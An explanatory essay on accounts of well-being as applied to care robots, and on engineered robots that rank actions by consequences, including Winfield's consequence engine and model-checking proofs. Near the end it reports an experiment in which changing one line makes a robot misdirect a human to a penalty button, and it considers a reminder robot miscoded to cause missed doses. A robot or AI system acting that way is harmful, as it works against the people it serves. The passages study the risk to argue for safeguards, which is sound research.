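On the desire account, well-being is getting what one wants, or would want if informed. The resident wants to talk to her sister, not to have the experience of talking to her sister, so the fake calls give her nothing she wanted. According to *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, a preference is satisfied if and only if the world matches it, and the person need not know about the match or feel anything.

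This is an advantage in the case of the fake calls, but it makes the simplest version of the account too broad. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger is later cured without Parfit knowing. It is implausible that the cure makes Parfit's own life go better. He therefore considers the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. The wish not to be deceived is one of these, so on this theory an undetected lie makes a person's life worse if she has that wish.

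Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, gives another argument for the preference-satisfaction account. He ultimately wants his own preferences to be satisfied, which does not always mean being happier, so he thinks the nicest way to treat others is to satisfy theirs. He compares this to the Golden Rule.

A person's actual desires at a given moment are a poor guide for the robot. Crisp describes a boy who is so angry with his mother for keeping him from a nightclub that he puts a gun to his head and wants to pull the trigger, though he would plainly be better off putting it down.

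Adding up satisfied desires over a whole life does not solve the problem either. Parfit imagines someone offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you will always have a free supply. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. Satisfying this strong desire every day raises the total, but hardly anyone would think the addiction had improved their life. A companion robot could do the same thing by making its user crave a chat each morning and then providing one.

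An account of well-being shouldn't exclude every desire that a person would rather not have. Someone in severe pain would rather not have the desire for the pain to stop, but that desire surely counts. Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about part of one's life considered as a whole, or all of it. For example, you would prefer not to be an addict, even after taking the morning cravings into account. The resident's "I want to go on living in my own flat" is a global preference, while "leave me alone" is usually a local one.

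A global preference may still rest on ignorance. Crisp's example is an orphan who has lived in a monastery since early childhood and chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what it would be like to work as a cook or a gardener. Many desire theorists therefore appeal to informed desires, the ones a person would have if they knew the relevant facts. Tomasik calls these idealised preferences and admits that different ways of idealising them may give very different results.

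A robot that follows the desire account should not act on a wish that the resident would have only if she were better informed. Suppose she does not want a hearing aid, but would want one if she learned what it could do for her. Fitting one now would not satisfy any desire she has, and Crisp argues that a theorist who still calls it a benefit has moved to an objective list account. The robot should instead explain hearing aids to her and see whether she comes to want one.

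Information may not help with adapted desires, which people have lowered to fit what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster compared people with such desires to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Suppose that the resident used to love the park, broke her hip, and now says she has no wish to go out. She already knows what the park is like, so more facts will not change her mind. Yet a robot that could take her there still seems to have something to offer her.

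Parfit suggests a useful test for such cases. His own example is a choice between reading *King Lear* at home and going to a party, neither of which he would have regretted. To find out which evening is better for him, he asks how strongly he would prefer each one if he had chosen it. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have stayed at home, staying at home is better. Similarly, if the resident would be very glad to have gone to the park and is only mildly content at home, the park is better for her, even though she doesn't want to go. But a robot using this test might look for the option that leaves her gladdest because it changes her the most, which could lead back to something like the addictive drug. Adapted desires also aren't always mistakes. Someone who loses their sight and comes to prefer the radio to painting has not necessarily settled for too little.

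### Oesterheld's formal version for machines

Most formal work on utility takes the agents and their desires as given. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to derive both from a purely physical description of the world. Preference utilitarianism is act utilitarianism with well-being understood as the satisfaction of preferences. Oesterheld's world is a generalised cellular automaton, a collection of cells that each have one of a limited number of states, with a fixed rule that updates them all at every step. Nothing in it is labelled as a person. He therefore considers every finite pattern of cells, which he calls a structure, and asks what goal someone would probably have had if they had chosen it for a purpose. He answers with Bayes' theorem:

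P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Here s is a structure at a particular time, and u is a utility function that gives a number to every possible history of the world. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent trying to maximise u would choose s. P(u) is the prior probability of u, which is higher for simpler functions, so that a goal invented to fit a structure's exact behaviour does not win automatically. The welfare of the structure is then the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by these probabilities, where h is the history that actually occurs:

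W(s) = Σ P(u | s) × u(h)

The value of the whole history is the sum of W(s) over every structure that ever exists. Stones and clouds count as structures too, but Oesterheld relies on their most probable utility functions being constant, so no outcome is better or worse for them.

A highly simplified example with made-up numbers shows how the medication robot might make this inference. Under the first of two hypotheses, the resident wants the tablet's protection, and taking it is worth +10 to her. Under the second, she mainly wants to avoid the dizziness it causes, and taking it is worth −5. The robot starts with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so the expected value of taking the tablet is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. It then detects that she has opened the pill box and immediately shut it. If she would do this with probability 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.6 under the second, the probabilities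 of the hypotheses become 0.28 and 0.72. The expected value falls to 0.28 × 10 − 0.72 × 5 = −0.8, and the robot no longer has a reason to remind her to take the tablet.

This answer depends on the scale of the numbers. Oesterheld notes that doubling a utility function doubles its weight in a sum without changing the preferences it represents. He raises this as a problem for comparing different individuals and sets it aside, but it also arises when comparing hypotheses about a single person. If the value of protection were +20 instead of +10, the result would be +2.0 and the robot would remind her, but nothing in her behaviour shows which scale is right.

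No machine could run the full version of Oesterheld's formula, because it requires sums over all structures and all utility functions, and the prior he favours is impossible to compute exactly. He also warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and that this is hard to check because the total can't be computed. Tomasik, who gives thermostats an extremely small moral weight, would rather thwart ten million of them than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds, but nobody can say whether Oesterheld's formula would give the same ranking.

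In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Oesterheld gives a simpler argument for building machines that follow preferences. Critics of machine ethics often object that a machine strictly applying some principle would bring about a result that nobody wants, such as a dictatorship or a perfect but boring world. Oesterheld replies that if nobody wants the result, a machine that satisfies preferences will not bring it about. This is an advantage, but the machine must first infer the preferences correctly, and some people do want results that are bad. He also rejects hedonism for machines because he thinks pleasure cannot be defined for arbitrary agents without referring to preferences. The makers of a care robot need a definition only for humans, whose winces and complaints are often a clear enough sign of displeasure.

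### The objective list

On the objective-list account, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and being aware of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived, manipulated, or deprived of liberty or dignity.

The case for such a list comes mainly from desires that seem bad for the person who has them, even when that person is fully informed. John Rawls imagined someone who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Parfit adds that the man knows he could make great progress in a useful part of applied mathematics. He also imagines a man who most wants to cause as much pain as he can without anyone finding out. On the Success Theory, these could be the best lives for the two men, but a list theorist can deny this. List theorists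 also explain ordinary desires differently. They think people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them, while desire theorists think deception is bad for people because they don't want it.

Critics find the account elitist, since it implies that opera or philosophy might be good for people who hate them. Crisp mentions several replies. The list can include autonomy, as James Griffin's does, so that living by your own informed choices is part of a good life. A person can also believe that opera is good for everybody and still oppose making anyone listen to it, because an account of well-being does not by itself justify interfering with people. Finally, a list theorist can accept that a theory might be both elitist and true.

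Designers who give a robot an objective list of goods need a practical way to compare the items. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubted that any theory could do this in general, because the comparisons depend so much on context. Crisp answers that people already weigh different goods in their own lives, for example when they consider a well-paid job far from their friends. They do, but the robot needs to know how the resident's knowledge compares with her friendships, and the list doesn't contain that information. If the robot asks her, her preferences will set the weights, and the result will be closer to a desire account than it first appears.

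A robot using a list would track things such as whether she has seen her friends, whether she is learning anything, and whether what it tells her is true. The robot can check the last of these more easily than her happiness. It would also count the imitation of her sister's voice as a harm, even if she loved it.

### The eudaimonic account

On the eudaimonic account, well-being consists in functioning fully as a human being and developing one's capacities. The account goes back to Aristotle, who argued that the good of any being lies in performing its characteristic activity well. For humans this activity is using reason, so to live well is to reason and act virtuously. Perfectionists hold that things are good for people because they perfect human nature. Their theory may produce much the same list as Parfit's, but it explains why the items are there.

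The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci brought this tradition into research on well-being. In a 2001 review they contrasted the hedonic approach, which concerns pleasure and pain, with the eudaimonic approach, which concerns how fully a person functions. In their own theory, people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness to other people. These needs give a robot more definite things to look for than Aristotle's account does. It could record what the resident decides and does for herself, and how often she sees people who matter to her.

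In his argument, Aristotle seems to confuse being a good human with having a life that is good for oneself. One can agree that an excellent human would be virtuous and still think that a lazier person has a better life. Crisp replies on Aristotle's behalf that much of the *Nicomachean Ethics* describes virtuous and vicious lives, and that these descriptions may persuade readers without the argument. Ryan and Deci do not need the argument either, because they treat the importance of the three needs as a psychological hypothesis. But if the evidence for the needs is that people feel better when they meet them, a hedonist can accept all of that evidence and regard autonomy and competence as causes of well-being rather than parts of it.

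Old age and illness make the eudaimonic account harder to apply. If well-being is the full exercise of human reason, a person with advanced dementia seems to have little left to gain. Crisp mentions philosophers who think different accounts may be right for different individuals, such as adults and children. Someone who shares this view could use a eudaimonic account for the medication robot's resident, whose mind is clear, and hedonism for a person with severe dementia. The robot would then have to determine when to switch from one to the other.

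### Four cases

The following table shows how the accounts differ in particular cases. The objective list used here contains pleasure, health, friendship, knowledge and autonomy. In the refused-dose case, the resident knows that skipping her tablets raises her risk of a stroke, but she hates the dizziness the tablets cause.

| Case | Hedonism | Desire account | Objective list | Eudaimonic account |
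|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot seal comforts a woman with dementia, who thinks it is alive | Good for her | Bad if she wants a real animal or wants not to be fooled | Mixed: more pleasure, but a false belief | Mixed: calmer, but no real relationship |
| The resident refuses a dose | Bad if the likely suffering from a stroke outweighs the dizziness | Good if the refusal reflects her informed, global desires | Mixed: health against autonomy | Mixed: she uses her judgement, but risks her capacities |
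| A robot does every chore for a man who could still do some | Good if he enjoys the rest and stays well | Good unless he wants to remain independent | Mixed: more free time, less autonomy | Bad unless he uses the time for something demanding |
| A companion robot displaces human company | Good if its company is more pleasant overall | Bad if she wants friends who care about her | Bad: lost friendship | Bad: lost relatedness |

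Some of these differences would disappear with better predictions. If doing no chores makes the man weak and bored within a year, a hedonist robot should leave him the washing-up, just as a eudaimonic one would. The two accounts disagree only if he stays cheerful, because the eudaimonist would still think he has lost something and the hedonist would not.

The accounts treat the woman's refusal of the dose differently. A hedonist takes it as evidence of how unpleasant the dizziness is, but the robot may still conclude that she is wrong about what will make her suffer least. For a desire theorist, an informed refusal largely settles what is good for her. A list theorist and a eudaimonist both see some value in her making the decision, even if she makes it badly. Whether the robot may press her to take the tablet is a separate question, because a person can have the right to do something that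 harms her.

The companion robot is the closest example in the table to Nozick's experience machine, which offered the feeling of making a friend. Hedonists think it makes no difference in itself whether the companion feels anything, but list theorists think it does, because friendship requires a friend who can feel something too. It also matters whether the robot displaces human visitors. If nobody would have visited her anyway, the robot has not deprived her of any friendships, and even a list theorist can welcome it for the pleasure it gives.

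### Robot pets and deception

The robot seal has provoked the sharpest disagreement. In a 2002 paper on robot pets, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that people can benefit significantly from them only by deluding themselves about what the robots are. He thought this self-delusion violated a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that designing robots to encourage it was unethical. In 2006, he and Linda Sparrow extended the criticism to elderly care, objecting to robots as substitutes for real social contact.

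The psychologist Sherry Turkle makes a similar complaint. Loh and Loh (2023) report in *Social Robotics and the Good Life* that she thinks humanised robots offer only an "illusion of relationship" and that "simulated love is never love". Loh and Loh suggest reading this as a claim about the good life, which depends partly on relationships with other people. On that reading, the mistake is to replace those relationships with an imitation.

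One reply is that people can treat a machine as if it were alive without believing that it is. Children do this with dolls, and many owners of robot pets may be playing in the same way. Loh and Loh cite Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who regard the human tendency to see machines as lifelike as a tool for better interaction, not an error. They also cite Kate Darling, who thinks it is good to encourage this tendency where it helps the technology do its job. These replies work for a user who knows that the seal is a machine, but the woman in the table does not know this.

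A better reply in her case is that a duty to see the world accurately makes little sense if she can no longer fulfil it. If a carer told her every morning that the seal is a machine, she would be upset each time and would have forgotten by the afternoon, much like the man with the toaster.

This reply does not fully answer the objection. Suppose that all her life she hated being fooled and said so. On the Success Theory, her earlier desires may still count, and the deception would then be bad for her even though she no longer minds. Parfit suspects that counting past desires is a weakness of the theory. If the seal calms her and nobody visits her less because of it, it seems cruel to take it away for the sake of a wish she can no longer remember. The objection is stronger when a robot deceives the medication robot's resident, who would mind if she found out, or when a seal gives relatives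 an excuse not to visit.

### Choosing without a settled account

Philosophers have debated these accounts for centuries, and a robot's makers must choose one before the debate is settled. They could use a hybrid account, on which certain things are good for people only if they also enjoy or want them. Parfit and several later philosophers have considered views of this kind. A hybrid account avoids the charge of elitism, since it doesn't count opera as good for a person who hates it. It also explains why the grass-counter's satisfied desire may be worth little. It works less well for harms. If deception harms people only when they dislike it, the fake telephone calls are harmless as long as they are convincing. If deception harms people regardless, the designers still have to weigh that harm against the pleasure of the calls.

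The robot could instead act only when every account favours the same action. Relieving severe pain and preventing a fall are usually good for people on all four accounts, so a designer could handle many such cases without choosing among them. But the accounts often diverge in the table, and doing nothing when they diverge is also a choice. If the robot lets the man rest by default, he will lose the use of his hands, just as he would if the robot had decided that rest was best for him.

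A third possibility is to give each account a credence (a degree of confidence that it is correct) and maximise expected well-being across them. In the example of the man with the chores, the robot could either do all of them or share them with him. The credences and scores are again fictional.

| Account | Credence | Do all the chores | Share the chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.3 | +4 | +2 |
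| Desire account | 0.3 | +3 | +2 |
| Objective list | 0.2 | −1 | +3 |
| Eudaimonic account | 0.2 | −6 | +4 |
| Weighted total | | 0.7 | 2.6 |

Sharing the chores scores highest overall, even though doing everything for him scores higher on hedonism and the desire account, which have a combined credence of 0.6. This is possible because the method lets a large loss on one account outweigh small gains on others. But it assumes that a point of pleasure is worth the same as a point of human functioning, and none of the accounts provides a way to convert its scores into another's. If the hedonist scores were more than about 4.2 times as large, doing all the chores would score highest. The result also depends on how one counts the accounts. The eudaimonic account is arguably a version of the objective list, so dividing credence equally among the four would give that family half the total regardless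 of the arguments for it.

The designers could therefore vary the credences and the scales and see whether the best action changes. If it stays the same across every reasonable setting, the robot can go ahead. Otherwise, the robot should usually ask the person, because his answer is useful on every account of well-being. It is evidence of what he enjoys and wants, and he exercises autonomy and reason by giving it. The woman with the seal may not be able to answer, so her carers and relatives would have to decide how much her comfort matters compared with the truth.

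## How have robots been built to rank actions by consequences?

Engineers who design machines to rank actions by their results have usually defined well-being as something the machine can calculate. Jeremy, a program by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, adds up pleasure. Utilibot, which exists only as a design, would start with vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. Alan Winfield and his colleagues built their consequence engine and ran it on real robots, but it covers only physical dangers such as falls and collisions.

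### Jeremy's sum of pleasures

Jeremy, which takes its name from Bentham, turns hedonistic act utilitarianism into a formula. For each person, the program multiplies the intensity of the pleasure by how long it would last and how probable it is, then adds up the results:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensityᵢ × durationᵢ × probabilityᵢ)

Displeasure has a negative intensity, and Jeremy recommends the action with the highest total. The program makes no predictions, so its user has to estimate all three quantities for every person and every action. Jeremy therefore meets only the last of Gips's four requirements, evaluating the results.

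Suppose a user asks Jeremy whether the medication robot should remind the resident now or wait for her call to end. All the figures are invented. An interruption would certainly give her ten minutes of mild displeasure (−1 × 10) and her sister five (−1 × 5), or −15 in total. A stroke would mean strong displeasure (−2) for five years, which is about 2.6 million minutes. If missing one tablet raises her risk of a stroke by 1 in 100,000, a missed dose costs about 53 points. As before, she has a 0.1 chance of missing the tablet if the robot reminds her now and a 0.2 chance if it waits. Then:

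- Remind now: −15 − 0.1 × 53 = −20.3
- Wait: −0.2 × 53 = −10.6

Jeremy recommends waiting. But if the added risk of a stroke were more than about 1 in 35,000, it would recommend the reminder. Hardly any user could tell these two risks apart, and a doctor might know the true figure only to within a factor of ten. Because a stroke has a long duration, even a tiny probability of one greatly affects the total.

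The Andersons did not think Jeremy's theory covered all of ethics, and they based their medication-reminding robot on Ross's duties instead. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, they value the theory for showing that a plausible account of ethics can be computed in principle. This is a fairly modest result, because the calculation requires only multiplication and addition once the estimates are available.

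### Utilibot's model of the user and the home

Cloos wanted Utilibot to produce its own estimates. He called its decision software the Wellnet and divided it into four modules.

The User Network is a dynamic Bayesian network that estimates the user's health. An ordinary Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with tables showing how probable each effect is given its causes. A dynamic one repeats the diagram for successive moments, so the robot can also estimate what condition the user will be in next. A wearable monitor would send Utilibot the user's heart trace, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen, and the user would fill in a medical questionnaire. By Cloos's figures, for example, people with high blood pressure have four times the usual risk of a stroke. If such a person's heart trace changed and they reported numbness, the estimated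 probability of a stroke would rise further.

The Environment Network covers household hazards in the same way. It contains the probability of a fall given a wet floor, and of poisoning given carbon monoxide in the air. It also produces a map of the house that marks dangerous products and the places where injuries are most likely.

The Decision Network combines these two models, adds the actions the robot could take, and gives each possible outcome a utility. The scale runs from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. A body temperature of 108°F or more gets −1000, and Cloos suggests −800 for a high fever of 104°F.

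Cloos argues that this scale avoids arbitrariness because the best values of vital signs are facts about the human species. Those facts help to fix the two ends of the scale but not the points in between. A straight line from a normal temperature of 98.6°F to 108°F would put a fever of 104°F at about −150, while Cloos puts it at −800, though only as an illustration. The difference matters because the robot multiplies these numbers by probabilities. At −800, the fever is exactly as bad as a 90% chance of death and a 10% chance of perfect health (0.9 × −1000 + 0.1 × 1000 = −800), so the robot would prefer a treatment with slightly better odds to leaving the person with the fever. Any other number would also imply some gamble of this kind, and a designer would need to check that people would accept it.

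### The planner

A robot that judged each task separately might mop the kitchen and then call the resident in for tea. The fourth module, the Wellnet Planner, is meant to prevent such mistakes by considering sequences of decisions. It treats the problem as a Markov decision process, which is a model with these parts:

- a set of states, one of which is the starting state
- a transition model T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
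- a reward R(s) for being in state s.

The next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on anything that happened earlier. A solution is a policy, which specifies an action for every state the robot might enter. When the process eventually ends, the long-term value U of a state under the best policy is its own reward plus the expected value of what follows:

U(s) = R(s) + maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) × U(s′)

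Utilibot would find its policy by policy iteration. The planner starts with any policy and calculates the value of each state if the robot follows that policy. In any state where another action would do better, the planner switches to that action. It repeats the process until the policy stops changing.

The designers also have to choose the rewards, a second set of numbers that does not simply measure well-being. To make the robot hurry when someone has a stroke, Cloos would give a large reward for finding the telephone or the patient and a penalty for every other state. He would also penalise states in which the robot is spraying the worktop with cleaner while there is food on it. In training, the robot has to connect this penalty with the poisoning that could follow. But it would not need the penalty if it could reliably predict the poisoning, and penalties guard only against the dangers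 that the designers remembered.

The emergency plan shows how easily a mistake could get into the tables. If Utilibot detected a stroke, it would call an ambulance, give the patient aspirin and oxygen, and transmit their vital signs. Cloos describes these actions as non-threatening, but bleeding in the brain causes some strokes, and aspirin can make the bleeding worse. Nobody can reliably tell these strokes from others without a scan. If the tables had the wrong probability of aspirin causing harm, the planner would still find the best policy according to those tables.

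### Whether to mop the floor

Mopping would be one of Utilibot's first tasks, and Cloos equips it with a commercial robot mop. Someone could fall if they cross the floor before it dries. To use invented numbers, suppose that a clean kitchen is worth 5 points now and 4 points this afternoon. If the robot mops now, there is a 0.3 chance that the resident crosses the wet floor. If it waits until her usual nap time, the chance is 0.02. Each crossing carries a 0.05 chance of a fall, which subtracts 600 points.

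- Mop now: 5 − 0.3 × 0.05 × 600 = −4
- Wait: 4 − 0.02 × 0.05 × 600 = 3.4

The robot waits. Mopping now would be better only if a fall counted as a loss of less than about 71 points. Death is 2,000 points below perfect health on this scale, so a loss that small would suit a bruise better than a broken hip. The designers therefore do not need an accurate value for a fall here, though they do need one for the risk of a stroke in the Jeremy example.

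The robot could also ask her. Cloos suggests the question "will you be going in the kitchen area within the next twenty minutes?" If her answers are always right, the robot can mop at once in the 70% of cases where she says no, and wait in the rest. The expected value rises to 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3.4 = 4.52, so the question is worth asking unless the annoyance it causes her is more than about 1.1 points.

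But a scale of vital signs doesn't register annoyance unless it changes her pulse, so the first Utilibot could ask the question every twenty minutes without counting any harm. The scale doesn't register her pleasure in a clean kitchen either, so the 5 and the 4 would have to come from rewards that the designers attach to the task.

### From vital signs to happiness

Cloos, following Ryan and Deci, calls Utilibot 1.0's approach eudaimonic, but he reduces functioning to physiology. The robot's score leaves out autonomy, competence and relatedness, which are the needs in Ryan and Deci's theory. A man with excellent vital signs could score close to +1000 even if he hadn't left his armchair or spoken to anyone for a month.

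Starting with the body makes sense because sensors can detect medical emergencies and all four accounts of well-being usually favour treating them. Measuring only the body causes problems during the rest of the day, when nobody is in danger but the robot still has to choose what to do.

In version 2.0, utility would mean pleasure and pain. The robot would use experienced utility and a 36-item questionnaire in which users rate their own health. It would suggest exercise, read e-books aloud and listen to the user's worries. It would also stop assuming that its sensors reveal everything, so its planner would become a partially observable Markov decision process, which assigns a probability to each state the robot might be in. In version 3.0, well-being would approximate happiness. Since happiness depends heavily on other people, the robot would use game theory to consider a second person as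 well.

Cloos presents these versions as gradual improvements in both theory and technology. The technology does become more capable, but version 2.0 replaces the theory of version 1.0 instead of refining it. The tablets that lower the resident's blood pressure and make her dizzy would score well on vital signs but might score badly on pleasure and pain, depending on how likely a stroke is. An upgrade could therefore reverse the robot's advice even though nothing about the resident had changed, and the robot's makers would have to explain to her why it had stopped urging her to take the tablets.

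### The consequence engine

A consequence engine is a simulator inside a robot that predicts the outcome of each possible next action before the robot acts. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) introduces its engine with Winfield's example of a robot heading towards a hole, and adds a human who is walking towards it too. The engine gives each outcome a danger score, with 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

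| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous to the human, which here is to move ahead right and get in the way.

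Adding up the two danger scores would give the same answer here, since ahead right has the lowest total, at 8. But the methods would differ if a collision scored 6 for both the human and the robot. Its total would then be 12, and a robot that minimised the total would stand still and let the human fall. Under the actual rule, the robot would still go right, because its own safety matters only when the choice of action makes no difference to the human. The table also contains no probabilities. The engine simulates each action once and treats the result as what will happen, so it does not calculate expected utility.

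In the experiments, the ethical robot was an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, which Winfield and colleagues called A after Asimov. A second e-puck, H, stood in for the human. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm across, that A could detect and H could not. The engine went through the following loop every half second:

1. An overhead tracking system supplies the positions and headings of the robots.
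2. The engine picks one of about 30 possible destinations for A.
3. It simulates the next ten seconds, assuming that H will carry straight on.
4. It scores the result for danger and repeats the process with the next destination.
5. After the last destination, it passes all the scores to A's ordinary controller, which selects an action.

The limit of 30 came from the speed of the simulator, which ran about 600 times faster than real time. In half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, or 30 runs of ten seconds each. The e-puck's computer wasn't powerful enough for this, so the engine ran on a laptop and communicated with the robot over Wi-Fi.

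### One robot in danger, and then two

When A was alone, it always reached its goal without entering the hole. When H was heading for the hole, A saved it in every run by leaving its own path, coming close enough to trigger H's obstacle avoidance, and then returning to its route. The engine's predictions were imperfect because H never moved in a perfectly straight line, but the engine replaced them every half second with new ones based on H's actual position. The errors shrank as A came closer.

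Winfield and colleagues then added a third robot, H2, so that H and H2 approached the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, A saved at least one of them about 19 times (58%), including about 3 times (9%) when it saved both. It saved neither in the other 14 runs. In one of those, A moved towards both robots at once, reached neither in time, and turned back to its own goal.

A failed in this way because its engine did not favour either robot. The team turned the danger scores into movement with a mathematical function that pulled A towards any robot in danger. When two robots were equally far from the hole, the pulls balanced. A's successes came from small random differences in when and where the robots started. Sometimes these led the engine to detect one danger half a second earlier, and A set off in that direction. If it finished the first rescue quickly enough, it could attempt the second.

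Robot A's constant recalculation helped it to save a single robot but probably made matters worse when there were two. It didn't store its decision to save H, so it could turn towards H2 at any new cycle. Winfield and colleagues describe this as a dilemma. They could have programmed A to choose one robot, but they didn't because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones.

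The dilemma isn't very difficult ethically, however. Almost everyone would agree that saving either H or H2 is better than saving neither, though they may disagree about which to save. A could have tossed a coin and kept to the result. Act utilitarians would also accept this, since the two rescues are equally good and both are better than hesitating. A rule for breaking ties would raise harder ethical questions if H and H2 were people who differed in some way that might matter, such as age.

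### A humanoid version

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, moved the idea to Nao robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. They put the consequence engine in a separate Ethical Layer, which checks the behaviour that the robot's normal controller proposes and can override it. Engineers can test or replace this layer without rebuilding the rest of the robot.

A second Nao played the human. About once a second, the layer guessed from the direction of the human's gaze which of two locations she was walking to, one of which could be dangerous. It then considered sending the robot to either location or to one of three points on her path, and predicted where both of them would end up. Each agent's final position received a score q between 0 and 1:

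q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres from the dangerous location. The score is about 0.08 at the location itself, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If the human was safe and had given no order, the layer added her score to the robot's. Otherwise it used only her score. It overrode the controller when the best option scored more than 0.2 above the worst.

The robot followed Asimov's laws as intended. It avoided the dangerous location when left to itself, but went there if the human ordered it to. When the human walked towards danger, it stepped into her path, even if she had ordered it to go elsewhere.

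Vanderelst and Winfield then had two humans walk towards two dangerous locations. The robot went to the slower one, who was further from danger. A sensible rescuer would first stop the person closest to danger and then try to reach the other. Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen the robot's choice, which they attribute to the layer looking for the best result of a single action.

The robot goes wrong because the layer considers only one action at a time. Suppose it can stop the slower person a metre from danger, which scores almost 1.00, or the faster one at 40 cm, which scores 0.82. Whoever it doesn't stop reaches the dangerous location and scores 0.08. Going to the slower person gives a total of about 1.08 and going to the faster one gives 0.90, so the robot goes to the slower one. Stopping the faster person first and then the slower one could give about 1.8, but the layer doesn't consider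 that sequence. The robot therefore abandons the person it most needs to help, even though the scoring is reasonable and the predictions are roughly right.

A simulator that predicts where people will walk is little help in deciding when to remind someone to take a tablet. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that the layer could handle this case by looking up the expected benefit or harm in a database, or getting it from a health worker, instead of simulating the patient. This would give the robot the average effect of missing a dose, but not how likely the resident is to remember the tablet after her call.

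### What formal verification could prove

Tests can miss a fault such as the one with two humans, because they cover only some of the situations a robot might meet. In model checking, a computer goes through every possible run of a program and checks whether a stated property always holds. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* applies model checking to a rewritten version of Winfield's consequence engine.

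Because model checking needs a limited number of situations, Winfield and two colleagues replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that no human ever fell in, because sometimes the hole was between the robot and the human. It did prove that if the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, that human never fell in.

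One human never fell into the hole, and the other fell in with a probability of 0.71875. This probability arose because the robot moved first to the far corner, which left the hole between it and the second human. The result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares, and the figure is not an estimate for real robots.

The team also checked the engine without an arena. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human or the robot falling into the hole, and the human or the robot colliding with something. In all 65,536 resulting cases, the engine chose an action that put the human in the hole only if every other action would do so too.

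The proof is stronger evidence than any number of test runs that the engine follows its priorities, but it does not show that the priorities are good. The engine first keeps the actions that are best for humans and only then considers the robot, so it cannot slightly inconvenience a person to save the robot from destruction. It also cannot treat an outcome as worse in one context than in another. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* acknowledges that this approach will be too simple for many situations, especially in homes, where a robot may have to balance privacy against reporting a problem. The proof does not check the simulator's predictions either. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the human will stop, the engine can follow its priorities correctly and still let her fall.

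### Changing one line of code

A robot that can predict what would help someone can usually also predict what would hurt them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) tested this with a version of the shell game. Two Naos stood in an arena with two large buttons, one that earned a reward and one that brought a penalty. One Nao had the Ethical Layer, and the other again played the human. Only the robot with the Ethical Layer knew which button was which. It could walk to either button, point to either one, or do nothing.

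The layer calculated a score for each agent from its final distance to the wrong button. By changing one line, which determined how these scores counted, the researchers produced three different robots:

| Robot | Value of an outcome | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Points to the right button if she is heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | The robot's own score | Goes to the right button itself, whatever she does |
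| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Points to the wrong button if she is heading for the right one |

The aggressive robot gains nothing from its behaviour. It just causes the human to lose.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse of such robots and that laws are needed too. They consider making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server before it will work, but doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker.

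The experiment exaggerates the danger in one respect. The layer's predictions were based on the human always going where the robot pointed, and the robot that played her did so. A real person would probably stop trusting the robot after losing a few times. But the medication robot's resident might not notice for months that its reminders came when she was likely to ignore them. The change could also be an accident. If a programmer entered the value of a missed dose as +10 instead of −10, the robot would start choosing reminder times that made her likely to miss it, which a simple alarm clock can't do even when it fails.

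### The cost of predicting consequences

These robots consider few actions and look only a short way ahead, partly because the number of possible plans grows very quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) separates choosing from predicting by imagining an oracle that instantly gives the value of any action or plan. To find the best of n single actions, a machine has to consult the oracle n times. If it can combine actions, it has to check every combination, because two actions together may have effects that neither has alone. There are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, and many more if the order matters. Four actions give 15 combinations, or 64 plans when different orders count separately.

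With 30 actions, about as many as Winfield's engine tested, there are more than a billion combinations. At the engine's rate of 30 simulations every half second, checking them all would take about 207 days, even if each combination took no longer to simulate than a single move. A robot can't do this while someone walks towards a hole. But the humanoid robot that went to the wrong person had only ten actions, which give 100 plans of one or two different steps, so it probably had time to look one step further.

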